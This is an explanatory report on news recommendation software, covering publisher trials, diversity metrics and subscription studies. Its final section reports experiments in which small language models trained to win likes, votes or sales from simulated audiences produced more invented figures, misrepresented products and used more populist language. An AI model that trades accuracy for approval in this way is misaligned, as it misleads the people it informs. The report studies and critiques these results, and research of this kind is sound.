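In the Globe's A/B test, Sophi's homepage had a click-through rate more than 17% higher than the editors' version, and the newspaper says this helped raise its rate of new subscriptions by more than 10%. The Globe also reported that no reader had complained in a year or asked whether a computer was choosing the stories. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that readers were well served, because they could not know what an editor would have shown them instead.

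The Globe had a commercial interest in these results because it was selling Sophi to other publishers. In *AI in the Newsroom*, Hermida and Simon looked for independent evidence and found little. Much of the press coverage relied on the Globe's publicity and on award announcements. Hermida and Simon tried for several years to interview the people who developed Sophi, but without success.

Using a tool that detects software on websites, Hermida and Simon found Sophi on 49 news sites in 2022 and 55 in 2024, most of them local or regional titles owned by large media groups. The tool can miss copies built into other publishing software. In *Your Tech Stack Superpower*, Mather Economics, an analytics company that bought Sophi in 2023, puts the number at nearly 500. Hermida and Simon suggest that local publishers may accept more automation because they have less money and less national influence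 to protect. If so, this kind of software has spread furthest in places where only one newspaper may cover the town council.

### Choosing when to publish and send alerts

Software can help choose when a story is published as well as where it appears on the page. At the Globe, journalists could set a story's publication time themselves or let the software, Sophi, suggest one from past patterns, according to *I am an editor what can AI do for me*. Sophi also decided which stories to post on Facebook, and Digiday reports that this cut the newspaper's cost of gaining a customer there by 41%.

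The mathematics of timing is clearest for push alerts. *TIM* (2024) describes a system at Kuaishou, a video platform, that gives each user a daily quota of notifications. The system predicts the click rate p in each time slot, then chooses the number of notifications n for each slot to maximise:

Σ (p × n) − λ × Σ n²

The first part is the expected number of clicks, and the second is a penalty, scaled by λ, for sending many notifications close together. Suppose a reader has a quota of three alerts and predicted click rates of 6% in the morning, 4% in the afternoon and 2% in the evening. Three morning alerts would produce 0.18 clicks on average, and one in each slot would produce 0.12. With λ at 0.02, the best plan averages 1.5 alerts in the morning, 1 in the afternoon and 0.5 in the evening, and produces 0.14 clicks.

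Planning notifications in advance suits feature articles better than breaking news. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (2026) describes the usual alternative, which is to check at fixed intervals whether to send something. Long intervals can miss the best moment and short ones waste computing power, so the paper proposes software that decides both whether to send something and when to check again. At each check, the system described in *Should I send this notification?* (2022) skips users who have reached their daily limit, ranks the available items for everyone else, and records how people respond. The 2022 paper argues for relying less on a fixed limit, because someone following a breaking event may want many alerts that day and few on other days.

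*NU:BRIEF* (2021) reports a pilot with small and medium-sized publishers in which newsletters ranked by its software did as well on opens and clicks as those compiled by an editor, and took ten minutes to prepare instead of an hour.

All these results concern clicks, revenue or working time. No known study links automated scheduling to what readers believe. An effect is plausible because an alert shows the headline to people who never open the story, and its timing determines who sees it before hearing the news elsewhere. A newspaper could test for one by withholding an alert about the road charge from a random group of subscribers and asking all subscribers the next day what the council had decided.

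### An editor against an algorithm

Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, tested personalisation at a large German news outlet with more than 20 million monthly visitors. From December 2017 to May 2018, the outlet randomly assigned each visit either to a homepage ordered entirely by an editor or to one where software picked the fourth story and left the rest in the editor's order. The software chose from the roughly 80 stories that editors had already put on the page, picking one from the category the reader seemed most likely to click on, based on the reader's own history and what was popular that day.

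Over all visits, the software's choice got 1.1% fewer clicks than the editor's. But when Claussen and colleagues compared visits by the same person, the software's choice got about 4% more. The main reason for the difference is probably that the second comparison leaves out one-time visitors, about a fifth of the sample, whose tastes the software had no information about.

The editor did better with readers who had made up to about three earlier visits, and the software did better after about five. By 50 visits, the software's choice got 18.5% more clicks than the editor's, and further data added little. The data also had to be recent. For the first six days of January 2018, a programming error stopped the software from loading new information about individual readers, and its choice got 11% fewer clicks than the editor's.

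The software also did worse when the news was surprising, because past clicks are a poor guide to a story that nobody expected. Its advantage shrank on days when demand for some category of news was unusually high. On days with unexpected developments in Germany's coalition talks, political stories in the fourth slot got fewer clicks under the software than under the editor, and the same happened to sports stories during the Winter Olympics. *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (2023), a summary of the published study, adds that experienced editors did better than inexperienced ones. The study itself, by Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024), estimates that the best combination of editor and software could raise clicks by up to 13%.

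Personalisation also narrowed what people read. Claussen and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares of a reader's clicks in each category, multiplied by 10,000. Someone who reads only sport scores 10,000, and someone who splits their clicks equally between sport and politics scores 5,000. The average was about 7,500, and personalisation raised it by 6%. For someone who reads two categories, that is like the favourite's share of clicks rising from 85% to 88%. The narrowing was greater for frequent visitors and for people whose reading was already narrow.

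The 6% applies to clicks on the fourth slot, which received about 3% of the site's clicks, so the effect on a person's whole news diet was probably much smaller. Software that personalised the entire page could have a larger effect. The experiment did not measure what readers knew or believed.

The outlet earned most of its revenue from advertising and its editors watched their click figures closely, so this was not a contest between clicks and public value. Claussen and colleagues estimate that if software ordered the whole page and clicks rose by 3.75%, the outlet would earn an extra $18,270 a month. A newspaper charging $35 a month for a subscription would match one month of that gain with 44 people who subscribed for a year.

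### Polarising articles and subscriptions

Yan and Miller (2026), in *Engagement vs. Commitment*, tested whether the articles that hold readers' attention also persuade them to subscribe. They followed 119,913 registered readers of a European newspaper of record for 40 weeks in the late 2010s. Readers could open ten articles a month before they had to pay about $35 a month. Editors arranged almost the whole site by hand, and the newspaper did not use automated headline tests, so the study is about the effects of content, not of an algorithm that selects it.

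An LLM rated each of the 62,801 articles published in that time from 1 to 5 for us-versus-them language. A neutral report on a policy debate would score 1, and one that presented the debate as "elites" against "ordinary citizens" would score 5. Only 4.8% scored 4 or more, and Yan and Miller call these articles affectively polarising.

Simply comparing readers would be misleading. Someone who follows politics closely may both read more polarising articles and be more likely to subscribe, which could explain why a simple regression associates polarising clicks with more subscriptions. Yan and Miller therefore used two instrumental variables. An instrumental variable must change how many polarising articles people read without affecting their subscriptions in any other way.

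The first is the newspaper's changing supply of polarising articles. Suppose one reader mostly reads about politics and another about science. In a week when political coverage happens to be more confrontational, the politics reader will come across more polarising articles, even though their tastes haven't changed. Yan and Miller identified each person's interests from an early 12-week period and held them fixed, then tested whether people behaved differently in weeks when their usual topics became more polarising.

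The second instrument uses a national election in the middle of the study, which made readers in the newspaper's home country more interested in political coverage. Many other readers saw the same website but lived in a neighbouring country with the same language and no election. The instrument is whether someone was a home-country reader in the week of the vote or the week after, and this increased the number of polarising articles people read.

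The table gives the estimated effect of reading one more affectively polarising article in a week.

| Outcome | Using changes in supply | Using the election |
|---|---|---|
| Time on site | +11.6% | No clear effect |
| Chance of subscribing that week (average 0.63%) | +0.2 points, not significant | −1.6 points |
| Chance of a subscriber leaving that week (average 0.27%) | No clear effect | Increase of uncertain size |

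The gain in time on site is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). People opened more articles but did not visit on more days. Yan and Miller found no evidence that polarising articles increase subscriptions in ordinary weeks. They describe this result as precisely estimated, but the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, and the data are still compatible with an increase of 0.4 points, well over half the average rate.

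The gain in time and the loss of subscriptions also come from different instruments, so the study doesn't show that the same readers, in the same weeks, both spent longer on the site and became less willing to pay.

### How an effect can exceed the average rate

A reader with a 0.63% chance of subscribing cannot lose 1.6 percentage points. The estimate is larger than the average because it is a ratio. Around the election, home-country readers clicked on only 0.15 more affectively polarising articles a week than they otherwise would have, and their chance of subscribing fell by about 0.24 points:

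0.24 ÷ 0.15 = 1.6 points per extra click

The drop of 0.24 points is the change that occurred, and it is large, at more than a third of the average rate. The 1.6-point estimate scales that drop up to a full extra click, which the typical reader did not make. It describes people who read more of these articles because of the election. They may have been much more likely to subscribe than the average reader, in which case their subscription rate could fall further. The estimate does not mean that every polarising click lowers the subscription rate by 1.6 points, in an election or at any other time.

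The calculation also rests on the assumption that polarising articles caused the whole fall in subscriptions. If half of the fall had another cause, such as plentiful free election coverage elsewhere, the effect per click would be 0.8 points. Yan and Miller give several reasons to doubt such explanations. Subscription rates in the two countries had not been diverging before the election, home-country readers used the site more during it, and the estimate barely changed when they adjusted for logins and encounters with the paywall.

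These checks make it less likely that people had just lost interest in the newspaper, but they can't isolate the effect of polarising language from everything else that changed with the election. Yan and Miller also report losses of 1.3 points per click on nationalist articles and 5.3 points per click on articles that put economic growth ahead of the environment. Each calculation divides the same fall in subscriptions by a different increase in clicks, so these results are not independent confirmations. If the election had led people to read neutral voting guides more often, the same method would have shown a negative effect for those guides too.

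Yan and Miller value a new subscriber at $420, so they estimate that each polarising click loses $6.72 in subscription value and gains one to three cents in advertising revenue. Even the smallest loss within their 95% interval, $1.76, is at least 59 times the advertising gain. This comparison depends on the same assumption about the cause. If the assumption holds, a newspaper's ordinary dashboard would mislead its editors, because it would show that people who read polarising articles subscribe more.

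The study also tested whether readers avoid views they disagree with. When the newspaper published more articles that went against a reader's usual leaning on economics, globalisation or the environment, such articles made up a larger share of what that person read. This happened mostly among people whose reading was already balanced. Yan and Miller interpret this as a preference for balance, though people who paid no attention to political slant would respond the same way. The result is better evidence that readers did not filter out opposing views.

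### Whether subscriptions are a better target

People think more carefully about subscribing than about clicking. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the impulsive self may open the article about elites, while the reflective self decides whether the newspaper is worth $35 a month. A publisher that depends on subscriptions therefore has a reason to care whether people regret what they read, and Sophi's designers wanted its score to measure more than page views for a similar reason. Subscription income probably brings a general newspaper's commercial target closer to its editorial one, though Yan and Miller's study is only moderate evidence for this.

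The software's recommendations can still conflict with editors' judgement, even when its score is based on what readers value and includes subscriptions. At one time, articles about Donald Trump drew so many readers that the Globe could not produce enough to meet demand. Its editors went against the software's recommendations and published fewer of them because they were crowding out other important subjects.

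A partisan outlet may face the opposite incentive to a newspaper of record, because its subscribers may be paying to hear that their side is right. Yan and Miller accept that such readers may tolerate more us-versus-them language. The X experiment suggests that this matters beyond the outlet's finances, because once a recommendation has led people to follow an account, that account can keep supplying them with one side's view.

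Subscribers are also only part of the public. A careful report on the road charge might win many subscriptions and so be put behind a paywall, where most of the people who will pay the charge cannot read it. Sophi's paywall compared likely subscription revenue with advertising revenue and stopped showing payment requests to people who seemed unlikely to pay, according to Nieman Lab's *The Globe and Mail has built a paywall* (2021). That can leave a story open to more readers, but because showing them advertisements is expected to earn more than asking them to subscribe, not because they need the information.

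Subscriptions are too rare to guide software directly. In a one-week test, a publisher would need about 260,000 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement in a weekly subscription rate of 0.63%. That is more than twice the number of registered readers in Yan and Miller's whole study. A publisher that wants quick answers will have to predict who will subscribe from something more common, such as registrations, return visits or reading time. The software is then optimising engagement again, as a proxy for subscriptions, and the publisher has to keep checking that the proxy still predicts subscriptions and that important stories that sell few subscriptions still reach readers.

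## Trials and interviews on building editorial values into news recommenders

A newspaper that optimises for subscriptions can still bury important stories that persuade few people to subscribe. It could instead build its editorial values into the software. Suppose the local newspaper's guidelines say that readers should see the range of views on local issues. Before software can apply this guideline, the staff have to define "range of views", choose a way to measure it, label every article and set how much the measure counts against predicted clicks. They also have to add fixed rules, test the result and decide when an editor can overrule it. The guideline can lose some of its meaning at any of these steps.

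### Four ideas of what readers should see

Computer scientists usually define diversity as variety. One common measure, intra-list distance, is the average difference between every pair of items in a list. In *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations*, Vrijenhoek (2026) points out that the formula works for films, music and job candidates as well as news, because it doesn't specify which differences matter. A list containing a football report, a recipe and a film review would score well.

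Normative diversity starts from what a theory of democracy says readers should meet. Natali Helberger, a scholar of information law at the University of Amsterdam, laid the groundwork by linking news recommenders to four models of democracy. Applied to the road charge, they give different instructions:

- Liberal: people decide for themselves what to read. A resident who never opens council stories need not see this one.
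- Participatory: citizens have a part to play in their community, so everyone should hear about the charge, in a version that suits what they already know. Views appear in proportion to their support in society.
- Deliberative: people should weigh competing arguments, so each side gets equal space, in calm language.
- Critical: the news should give a platform to people it usually ignores, such as night-shift cleaners who drive in because no buses run, even if they are angry.

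*Recommenders with a mission* (2020) turned these models into measures that a publisher could calculate. The table gives Vrijenhoek's version of the targets in plain words. A dash means the model sets no target.

| Measure | What it compares | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | The list's topics with the reader's usual topics | Close match | Loose match | – | – |
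| Calibration (complexity) | The list's difficulty with what the reader usually reads | Close match | Close match | – | – |
| Fragmentation | One reader's stories with other readers' stories | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | The list's emotional strength with that of all available articles | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | The list's viewpoints with those available | – | In proportion | Equal | Inverted |
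| Alternative Voices | The presence of minority groups with that of the majority | – | Medium | Medium | High |

No homepage can meet all these targets, so the newspaper has to pick a model, and Vrijenhoek does not consider any of them better than the others. The newspaper's staff may not agree on one. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues interviewed people at a Dutch public broadcaster, a news organisation and a library, the interviewees meant very different things by diversity. Their aims included helping readers recognise themselves in the recommendations and introducing them to unfamiliar perspectives, which call for opposite scores on Calibration.

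### One list, two verdicts

Vrijenhoek and colleagues later developed RADio, a framework that puts all the measures into the same form. It compares the make-up of a list with the make-up of something else, using a formula called the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

divergence = ½ Σ P × log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q × log₂(Q ÷ M)

P is each viewpoint's share of the list, Q is its share of whatever the designer compares the list with, and M is the average of P and Q. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if no viewpoint has a share in both.

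Suppose 80% of what a resident has read about a road charge opposed it and 20% was neutral. Of the articles available today, 40% oppose the charge, 40% support it and 20% are neutral. The recommender can offer either of two lists of five stories.

| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Stories against, for and neutral | 4, 0, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Divergence from the reader's habits | 0 | 0.25 |
| Divergence from the available viewpoints | 0.25 | 0 |
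| Pairs of stories with different viewpoints | 40% | 80% |

A liberal recommender would choose List A because it matches the reader's habits exactly. A participatory recommender that used the available articles to represent public opinion would choose List B. The newspaper could truthfully report a perfect score for either list.

The order of the stories matters too. If List B puts the two opposing stories first and the two supporting ones last, a reader who stops after two has seen only one side. RADio can allow for this by giving more weight to stories higher in the list. If the first story counts fully, the second half as much, the third a third as much, and so on, List B's divergence from the available viewpoints rises from 0 to 0.05. That is still a good score for a list many readers would find one-sided. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), a study that uses RADio, switches this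 weighting off.

The available articles may also be a poor standard for judging diversity. If the newspaper's reporters had interviewed only drivers, a list full of opposition could match the available articles perfectly. Vrijenhoek accepts that a recommender cannot be more diverse than the articles it chooses from.

The Alternative Voices measure originally compared how often minority and majority groups appear. *Democratizing News Recommenders* uses the same name for a measure of how much the framing of recommended articles differs from what the reader has read before. A publisher could score well on the second measure without quoting anyone from a minority group.

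### Labelling the articles

The example assumes that somebody has labelled every article as for, against or neutral. Vrijenhoek considers such labelling extremely difficult even for people, and suggests counting mentions of political parties as an approximation. The newspaper's "range of views" would then mean a range of parties, and the measure would leave out residents who belong to none. Current language models can probably label opinions better than the tools available in 2020, when the measures first appeared, but the newspaper would still have to check the labels.

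In *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025) label each article's frame, the angle from which it presents an issue. A report on a road charge might have an economic frame if it concentrates on shop takings and a health frame if it concentrates on air pollution. Their software, which assigns one of 15 frames, correctly labelled 67% of a test set from the American news collection used to train it and 53% of 300 Portuguese articles.

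The researchers then used the software on Ekstra Bladet, a Danish tabloid, without reporting its accuracy in Danish. It gave 33% of the articles a morality frame, 17% a fairness frame and only 0.3% a political one. Tabloids do moralise, but morality and fairness were among the frames the software handled worst in Portuguese, so many of these labels may be wrong, and a recommender that used them to balance frames would be relying partly on errors.

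People can label content for the values a recommender should promote. Meese and Herbertson (2025), in *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, describe how Swedish Radio asks journalists to mark whether a story serves particular public service goals. The Dutch public broadcaster NPO polls thousands of people a day about the public value of programmes they have watched and uses the answers to weight its recommendations, so the ratings come only from people who chose to watch.

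Meese and Herbertson would avoid that problem by asking a representative sample of Australians to rate randomly selected articles from a month of news.com.au, a popular commercial site. Software would then estimate ratings for other articles from features of their headlines, such as emotional tone, unusual wording and how often Wikipedia users look up the people they name. They published the method before running the survey, so there are no results yet.

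Predicting the public value of other articles is the weak step. A headline that gave the wrong price for the road charge could have the same tone and name the same councillor as a correct one, and so get the same predicted public value. A story that named nobody well known might also score too low, though a survey could reveal this if enough people rated such stories highly.

### Weights and rules at Aftenposten

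Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, describe a working system in unusual detail. Aftenposten, Norway's largest printed newspaper, scores each article from 0 to 100 on three things and combines them:

score = 0.5 × popularity + 0.25 × recency + 0.25 × click-through rate

The recency score includes a number that journalists set when they publish a story to rate its importance. In the personalised version, the three weights fall to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 goes to the reader's predicted interest. The software predicts this from how that reader and other subscribers behaved over the past three weeks.

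If the road charge story scores 30 for popularity, 90 for recency and 40 for click-through rate, and a celebrity story scores 80, 40 and 70, the original formula ranks the celebrity story first, by 67.5 to 47.5. The personalised formula would rank the road charge story first, by 57 to 56, for a reader whose predicted interest is 95 in the road charge and 10 in the celebrity. For a reader with the opposite interests, the celebrity story's lead would grow from 20 points to 33.

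Journalists can do little to change this through the score. If they rated the road charge story highly enough to raise its recency score from 90 to 100, its total under the personalised formula would rise by only 2 points. Measures of readers' behaviour had 75% of the weight before personalisation and 80% after.

Aftenposten protects its editorial values mainly outside the formula. The software fills up to 90% of the front page, but editors place the first four articles by hand, and three or four more further down. They also decide which articles the software can choose from. Fixed rules guarantee a minimum number of certain types of article, such as opinion pieces, and limit how long articles from some sections stay eligible.

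### What the live tests measured

Holzleitner and colleagues compared the two formulas in an A/B test from 30 November 2023 to 2 January 2024. About 58,000 subscribers took part, all on mobile phones. The table covers only articles that software placed and at least one person clicked on.

| Outcome | Original formula | Personalised formula |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 52.4% | 60.1% |
| Articles seen per reader over the test | 22.5 | 19.8 |
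| Clicks per reader over the test | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Different articles seen per day, whole group | 142 | 245 |
| Share of clicks on popular articles | 87.6% | 84.0% |
| Inequality between sections in what readers saw (Gini index) | 0.650 | 0.615 |

About nine tenths of the rise in the click-through rate came from readers scrolling past fewer articles, not from clicking on more. They also spent about two seconds longer on each article they opened. Aftenposten adopted the personalised version after the test.

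Holzleitner and colleagues expect personalisation to make readers better informed in the long run, because the group saw more articles, spread more evenly across sections. But the 245 articles are the total for the whole group. Thousands of personal lists will together cover more articles than a shared formula that shows everyone much the same list, even if each personal list is narrow. The average reader saw fewer articles than before, and they do not report how varied each person's selection was. At the German outlet where an algorithm competed with an editor for one homepage slot, personalisation narrowed what individuals read.

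The same change would probably look worse on RADio's Fragmentation measure. If readers have fewer stories in common, a participatory or deliberative recommender is further from its target and a liberal one is closer. Aftenposten's hand-placed stories limit the loss of common stories because every reader still gets them.

The Gini index also does not measure which sections gain. News about Oslo fell from third to eighth among the sections that readers saw most. Politics dropped out of the top ten and football entered it, while debate and magazine articles moved up. These are rankings, so the changes in exposure could be small, and readers will have seen politics in other sections and in the articles that editors chose themselves. Still, an editor who wanted residents to know what their council had decided might not call this an improvement, even though the diversity score rose.

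In an earlier trial, in 2019, Lu and colleagues tested a recommender at Het Financieele Dagblad, a Dutch financial newspaper, that was meant to make the selection of articles more dynamic. According to Holzleitner and colleagues, they did this mainly by favouring newer articles. Over ten days and with about 1,100 readers, the recommendations became newer and more diverse, with no significant loss of accuracy. Whether they also became more dynamic depends on whether the newspaper's editors meant anything else by the word.

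Quality may be easier to protect than balance because it can also increase revenue. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a very large test by Iizuka and colleagues (2021) on a popular Japanese news app. Articles were sorted by quality, using experts and a set of simple rules, and the app then recommended only the better ones to some users. Those users clicked on more advertisements and bought more. Poor articles often attracted clicks but lost readers before the end, so a publisher that tracked only clicks would have missed the commercial benefit of quality.

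### What offline tests add

Most studies of editorial values in news recommenders do not test them on readers. In an offline test, researchers use old click records to work out how a recommender would have ranked past articles. These tests are cheap and let researchers try extreme settings that a newspaper would not risk, but they cannot show how readers would respond to the new ranking.

Dattawad and colleagues tested frame diversity this way. Their formula adds a frame term to the usual prediction of relevance:

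score = predicted relevance + λ × similarity to the frames the reader usually clicks on

A negative λ favours unfamiliar frames. Accuracy here is the chance that the system ranks an article the reader clicked on above one the reader ignored. On Brazilian news, lowering λ from 0 to −1 cut accuracy from 78% to 67%, and the average reader's list then included 1.8 frames that were missing from their history. On the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet, accuracy fell from 61% to 56%, with only 0.2 new frames per list. The Danish readers had already clicked on articles using nearly 12 of the 15 frames, so the recommender had few left to introduce.

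The Danish results also raise doubts about the control itself. With λ at 0, the frames in a reader's list diverged by 0.630 from those in their history. Favouring unfamiliar frames raised this to 0.655, as intended, but favouring familiar ones raised it slightly more, to 0.659. A publisher therefore could not rely on the control to increase diversity in one direction and reduce it in the other. Perhaps a strong preference for familiar frames fills the list with one or two favourites, which then differ from a broad history.

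*D-RDW* (2025), another offline study that used Ekstra Bladet's data, set a target value for each measure and ranked recommenders by how close they came to it. This improves on treating a higher score as better, because setting targets makes the researchers' aims explicit. But the available data limit what any offline test can show about democracy. Vrijenhoek examined the four most widely used public collections of news clicks and found that all came from commercial publishers, covered a few weeks at most and included no national election.

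### Whether readers' attitudes changed

Dutch and Norwegian readers were not asked what they knew or believed, and the offline tests had no readers. Mattis, Masur and colleagues (2024) did measure attitudes in *It ain't easy*. They randomly assigned 715 people to news selections with a low or high level of emotionally activating language and a low, medium or high level of alternative voices. They then measured tolerance, political participation and support for policies.

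Vrijenhoek reports that the effects were small at best. Meese and Herbertson add that participants had little interest in the more extreme selections, the kind the critical model calls for. This is evidence against large, quick benefits from this kind of diversity, but only weak evidence against small ones. An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two levels of language only if that difference is about 0.2 standard deviations or more. The shift in opinions after seven weeks on X's algorithm was smaller, at 0.12.

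The experiment also had to turn an idea into a measure, as a working recommender does. According to Vrijenhoek, Mattis and colleagues found it hard to create a convincing alternative voice. If participants did not experience the articles as alternative, the small effects are better evidence about the articles than about the theory.

### How editors and engineers divide the work

For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product managers at nine organisations, including the BBC, the Los Angeles Times and Der Spiegel. Seven of the nine personalised some part of their service. Almost all the interviewees said fixed rules, often written with editors, were essential to making the recommendations acceptable.

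One data scientist said a recommender had paired a report of arson attacks at a synagogue in New York with an article about Holocaust Memorial Day. The recommender matches articles by content, and both concerned Jewish people. The organisation's editors thought the pairing might be inappropriate, and the data scientist did not want every story about Jewish people to lead readers to one about the Holocaust.

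A rule to prevent this would be hard to write. A ban on linking stories about Jewish people to stories about the Holocaust would also separate a report on Holocaust denial from stories about the history that deniers distort. A language model might well spot the bad pairing if asked to check for insensitive combinations, but somebody has to think of that check first. In this case, a person found the problem by looking at the actual recommendations. The same data scientist's team uses special visual tools to show editors the recommendations so that they can spot such problems.

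A product manager told Kareem and colleagues that one rule removes political programmes from recommendations based on what a person liked, because the organisation does not want to promote a particular political persuasion. Other teams had written much the same rule in different ways. A value stated once in the guidelines can therefore have several versions in the code, and an editor who changes one may leave the others unchanged.

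Measuring what a recommender does can help editors keep control of it. Another product manager described using a dashboard to tell colleagues, "I can show you that, in fact, we are not doing what you asked." Without such a check, editors may not notice what the software promotes. Vrijenhoek found that two recommenders trained on the same news data behaved very differently, in ways nobody had chosen. One favoured sport, and the other almost always put a food article or recipe in the top three.

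Kareem and colleagues cite 22 interviews that Cools conducted at the BBC, mostly with technical staff. The BBC's policies and AI principles committed it to transparency and explainability, but its teams interpreted and applied these differently.

Vrijenhoek ran four two-hour workshops at Ekstra Bladet to bring editorial, technical and business staff together, and had them design their own measures of its recommendations. Some participants had never spoken to colleagues from the other departments. They wanted to know whether recommendations were newsworthy, niche or surprising, but they then had to define each term. Editors in particular found the finished measures hard to understand, which matters if they are responsible for noticing misleading scores.

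Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building*, describe similar difficulties with POPROX, a research platform that emails subscribers personalised selections of Associated Press stories. Subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics, but the prediction model accepts only headlines, so the team feeds it a written definition of each topic as if it were a headline. To judge whether the ratings have the right influence, they mostly read the results, a method they call "taste-testing" and do not find entirely satisfactory.

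The POPROX team also had no editors' list of the day's most important news. The Associated Press supplies top stories for each topic but not overall, so the team would have to select them with software. Published methods for increasing diversity and fairness and reducing bias were hard to combine, because several work by reordering the same list and one can undo another's changes. POPROX is a research service with a small staff, but a local newspaper would face the same problems with fewer specialists.

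One organisation in Kareem and colleagues' study dropped personalisation after six months because it worried about echo chambers and felt that personalised news went against its ethos. It now shows everyone the same selection and lets them filter by topic. This makes editorial control much simpler, but readers with unusual interests have to find relevant stories themselves.

### How much of a value survives

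Holzleitner and colleagues conclude that limited personalisation can serve both readers' needs and editorial goals. The tests at Aftenposten and Het Financieele Dagblad show that a publisher can improve a measure of an editorial value without losing clicks. But the measures covered newness, popularity and an even spread across sections, which a computer can calculate from timestamps, clicks and categories. Neither test addressed a value as contested as fairness to both sides of a dispute.

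A more basic objection is that expressing values as formulas changes them. Vrijenhoek calls this danger the "formalism trap" and accepts that the RADio measures simplify ideas that scholars have debated for decades. If the newspaper scores its range of views by counting labels, its staff may start commissioning articles to improve the count, and the guideline would come to mean only what the software can label.

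Publishers can also choose a comparison that makes them look good, as Lists A and B show. Vrijenhoek acknowledges that a company could exploit this, but argues that an exact measure is easier to criticise than a vague promise. That is a good reply if the publisher reveals what it measures and why. A score published without the comparison behind it would be less informative than the original guideline, because it would look more precise.

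The interviews support encoding part of a value and leaving the rest to editors. Editors can look over one homepage but not 58,000 personal ones, so they need a way to choose which lists to inspect. A newspaper could use a divergence score to choose them without also optimising the ranking for that score. If a resident's list contained only opposition to the road charge, the software would send it to an editor, who might see that the day's only news was a protest and leave the list alone. Staff would have less reason to try to improve the score, and a labelling error would waste an editor's time instead of distorting thousands of feeds.

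A newspaper that ranked by the score could check whether its lists still reflected the editorial value. Before switching, it would ask editors to judge the range of views in a sample of lists without telling them the scores, then repeat the test a year later. If the editors no longer found high-scoring lists more balanced than low-scoring ones, the software would be satisfying the measure but not the guideline. The editors' idea of balance might also have shifted towards the score by then, so the newspaper should include some judges who had never worked with the score.

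## Experiments on language models trained to please an audience

A newspaper's recommender can only choose among stories that reporters have already written. A language model writes its own answer to a resident's question about the road charge, so it can try as many versions as its developer will pay for. If people tend to prefer less accurate versions, choosing the most popular from a larger pool makes the chosen answer less accurate, as it does with headlines. The model can also write a different answer for each person and reply to their objections.

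*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o changed people's political opinions 41% more in conversation than through a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 changed them 52% more. Giving models information about the person increased the change by only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. But the researchers chose the position each model had to argue for. A model that aims to please can also tailor the position to its audience, for example by telling drivers that a charge on driving is unfair and cyclists that it is overdue.

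### Training posts to win likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media. In the social media task, a model read a news article and wrote two posts about it, with instructions to aim for the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". GPT-4o mini then played 20 characters, each of whom picked which post they would like.

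El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the post that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before that post. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each character thought of the two posts. They trained each model on 1,024 articles and tested it on 1,024 others.

GPT-4o checked the posts for disinformation, which in this task meant any number or statistic not in the article. For example, one article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave the toll as 80. The check would miss false claims that contained no numbers, and it would count correct figures that the model had added from memory as disinformation. Human labels matched GPT-4o's on 18 of 20 examples.

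The paper's best-known result, for Qwen trained with text feedback, is that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The audience preferred the trained model's posts to the untrained model's in 57.5% of comparisons, which is 7.5 points above the 50% expected if the two were equally appealing. Disinformation rose from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49.

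El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, which GPT-4o mini simulated using short demographic profiles instead of biographies. The table shows both sets of results for the social media task.

| Model and training | Biographies: preferred to untrained model | Biographies: disinformation, before and after | Profiles: preferred to untrained model | Profiles: disinformation, before and after |
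|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% | 52.4% | 2.70% → 2.38% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 55.7% | 2.70% → 4.79% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% | 55.1% | 5.86% → 4.39% |
| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | 55.8% | 5.86% → 5.66% |

Llama became more popular and less prone to invent numbers with both audiences. Averaged over the four combinations of model and training, disinformation rose from 4.7% of posts to 5.2% with the first audience and stayed at 4.3% with the second. El and Zou report larger average increases, of 71.1% and 9.2%, because they average the relative changes, which gives great weight to Qwen's rise from a very low starting rate.

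Chance can also noticeably affect rates this low. Before training with either audience, Qwen's rate was 1.66% in one set of tests and 2.70% in the other. Chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, but El and Zou report only one trained model for each combination, and another training run might have ended differently.

The results for sales and elections are more consistent in that misrepresentation of products and populist language rose in every combination, with both audiences. Populist language was already common, and rose from 26.7% of Qwen's campaign statements to about 30% with the first audience. Misrepresentation was rare, at roughly 1–4% of sales pitches before and after training. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more election disinformation, but these figures come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively.

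### How much the simulated audience matters

El and Zou had one model play all the characters who judged the social media posts, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and did not ask any people which posts they would like. The characters may therefore have shared the model's tastes. They also chose between posts without seeing the article. El and Zou accept that real people might recognise and penalise an invented fact. People would be less likely to catch an invented death toll from a recent event, because few of those scrolling through a feed could check it from memory.

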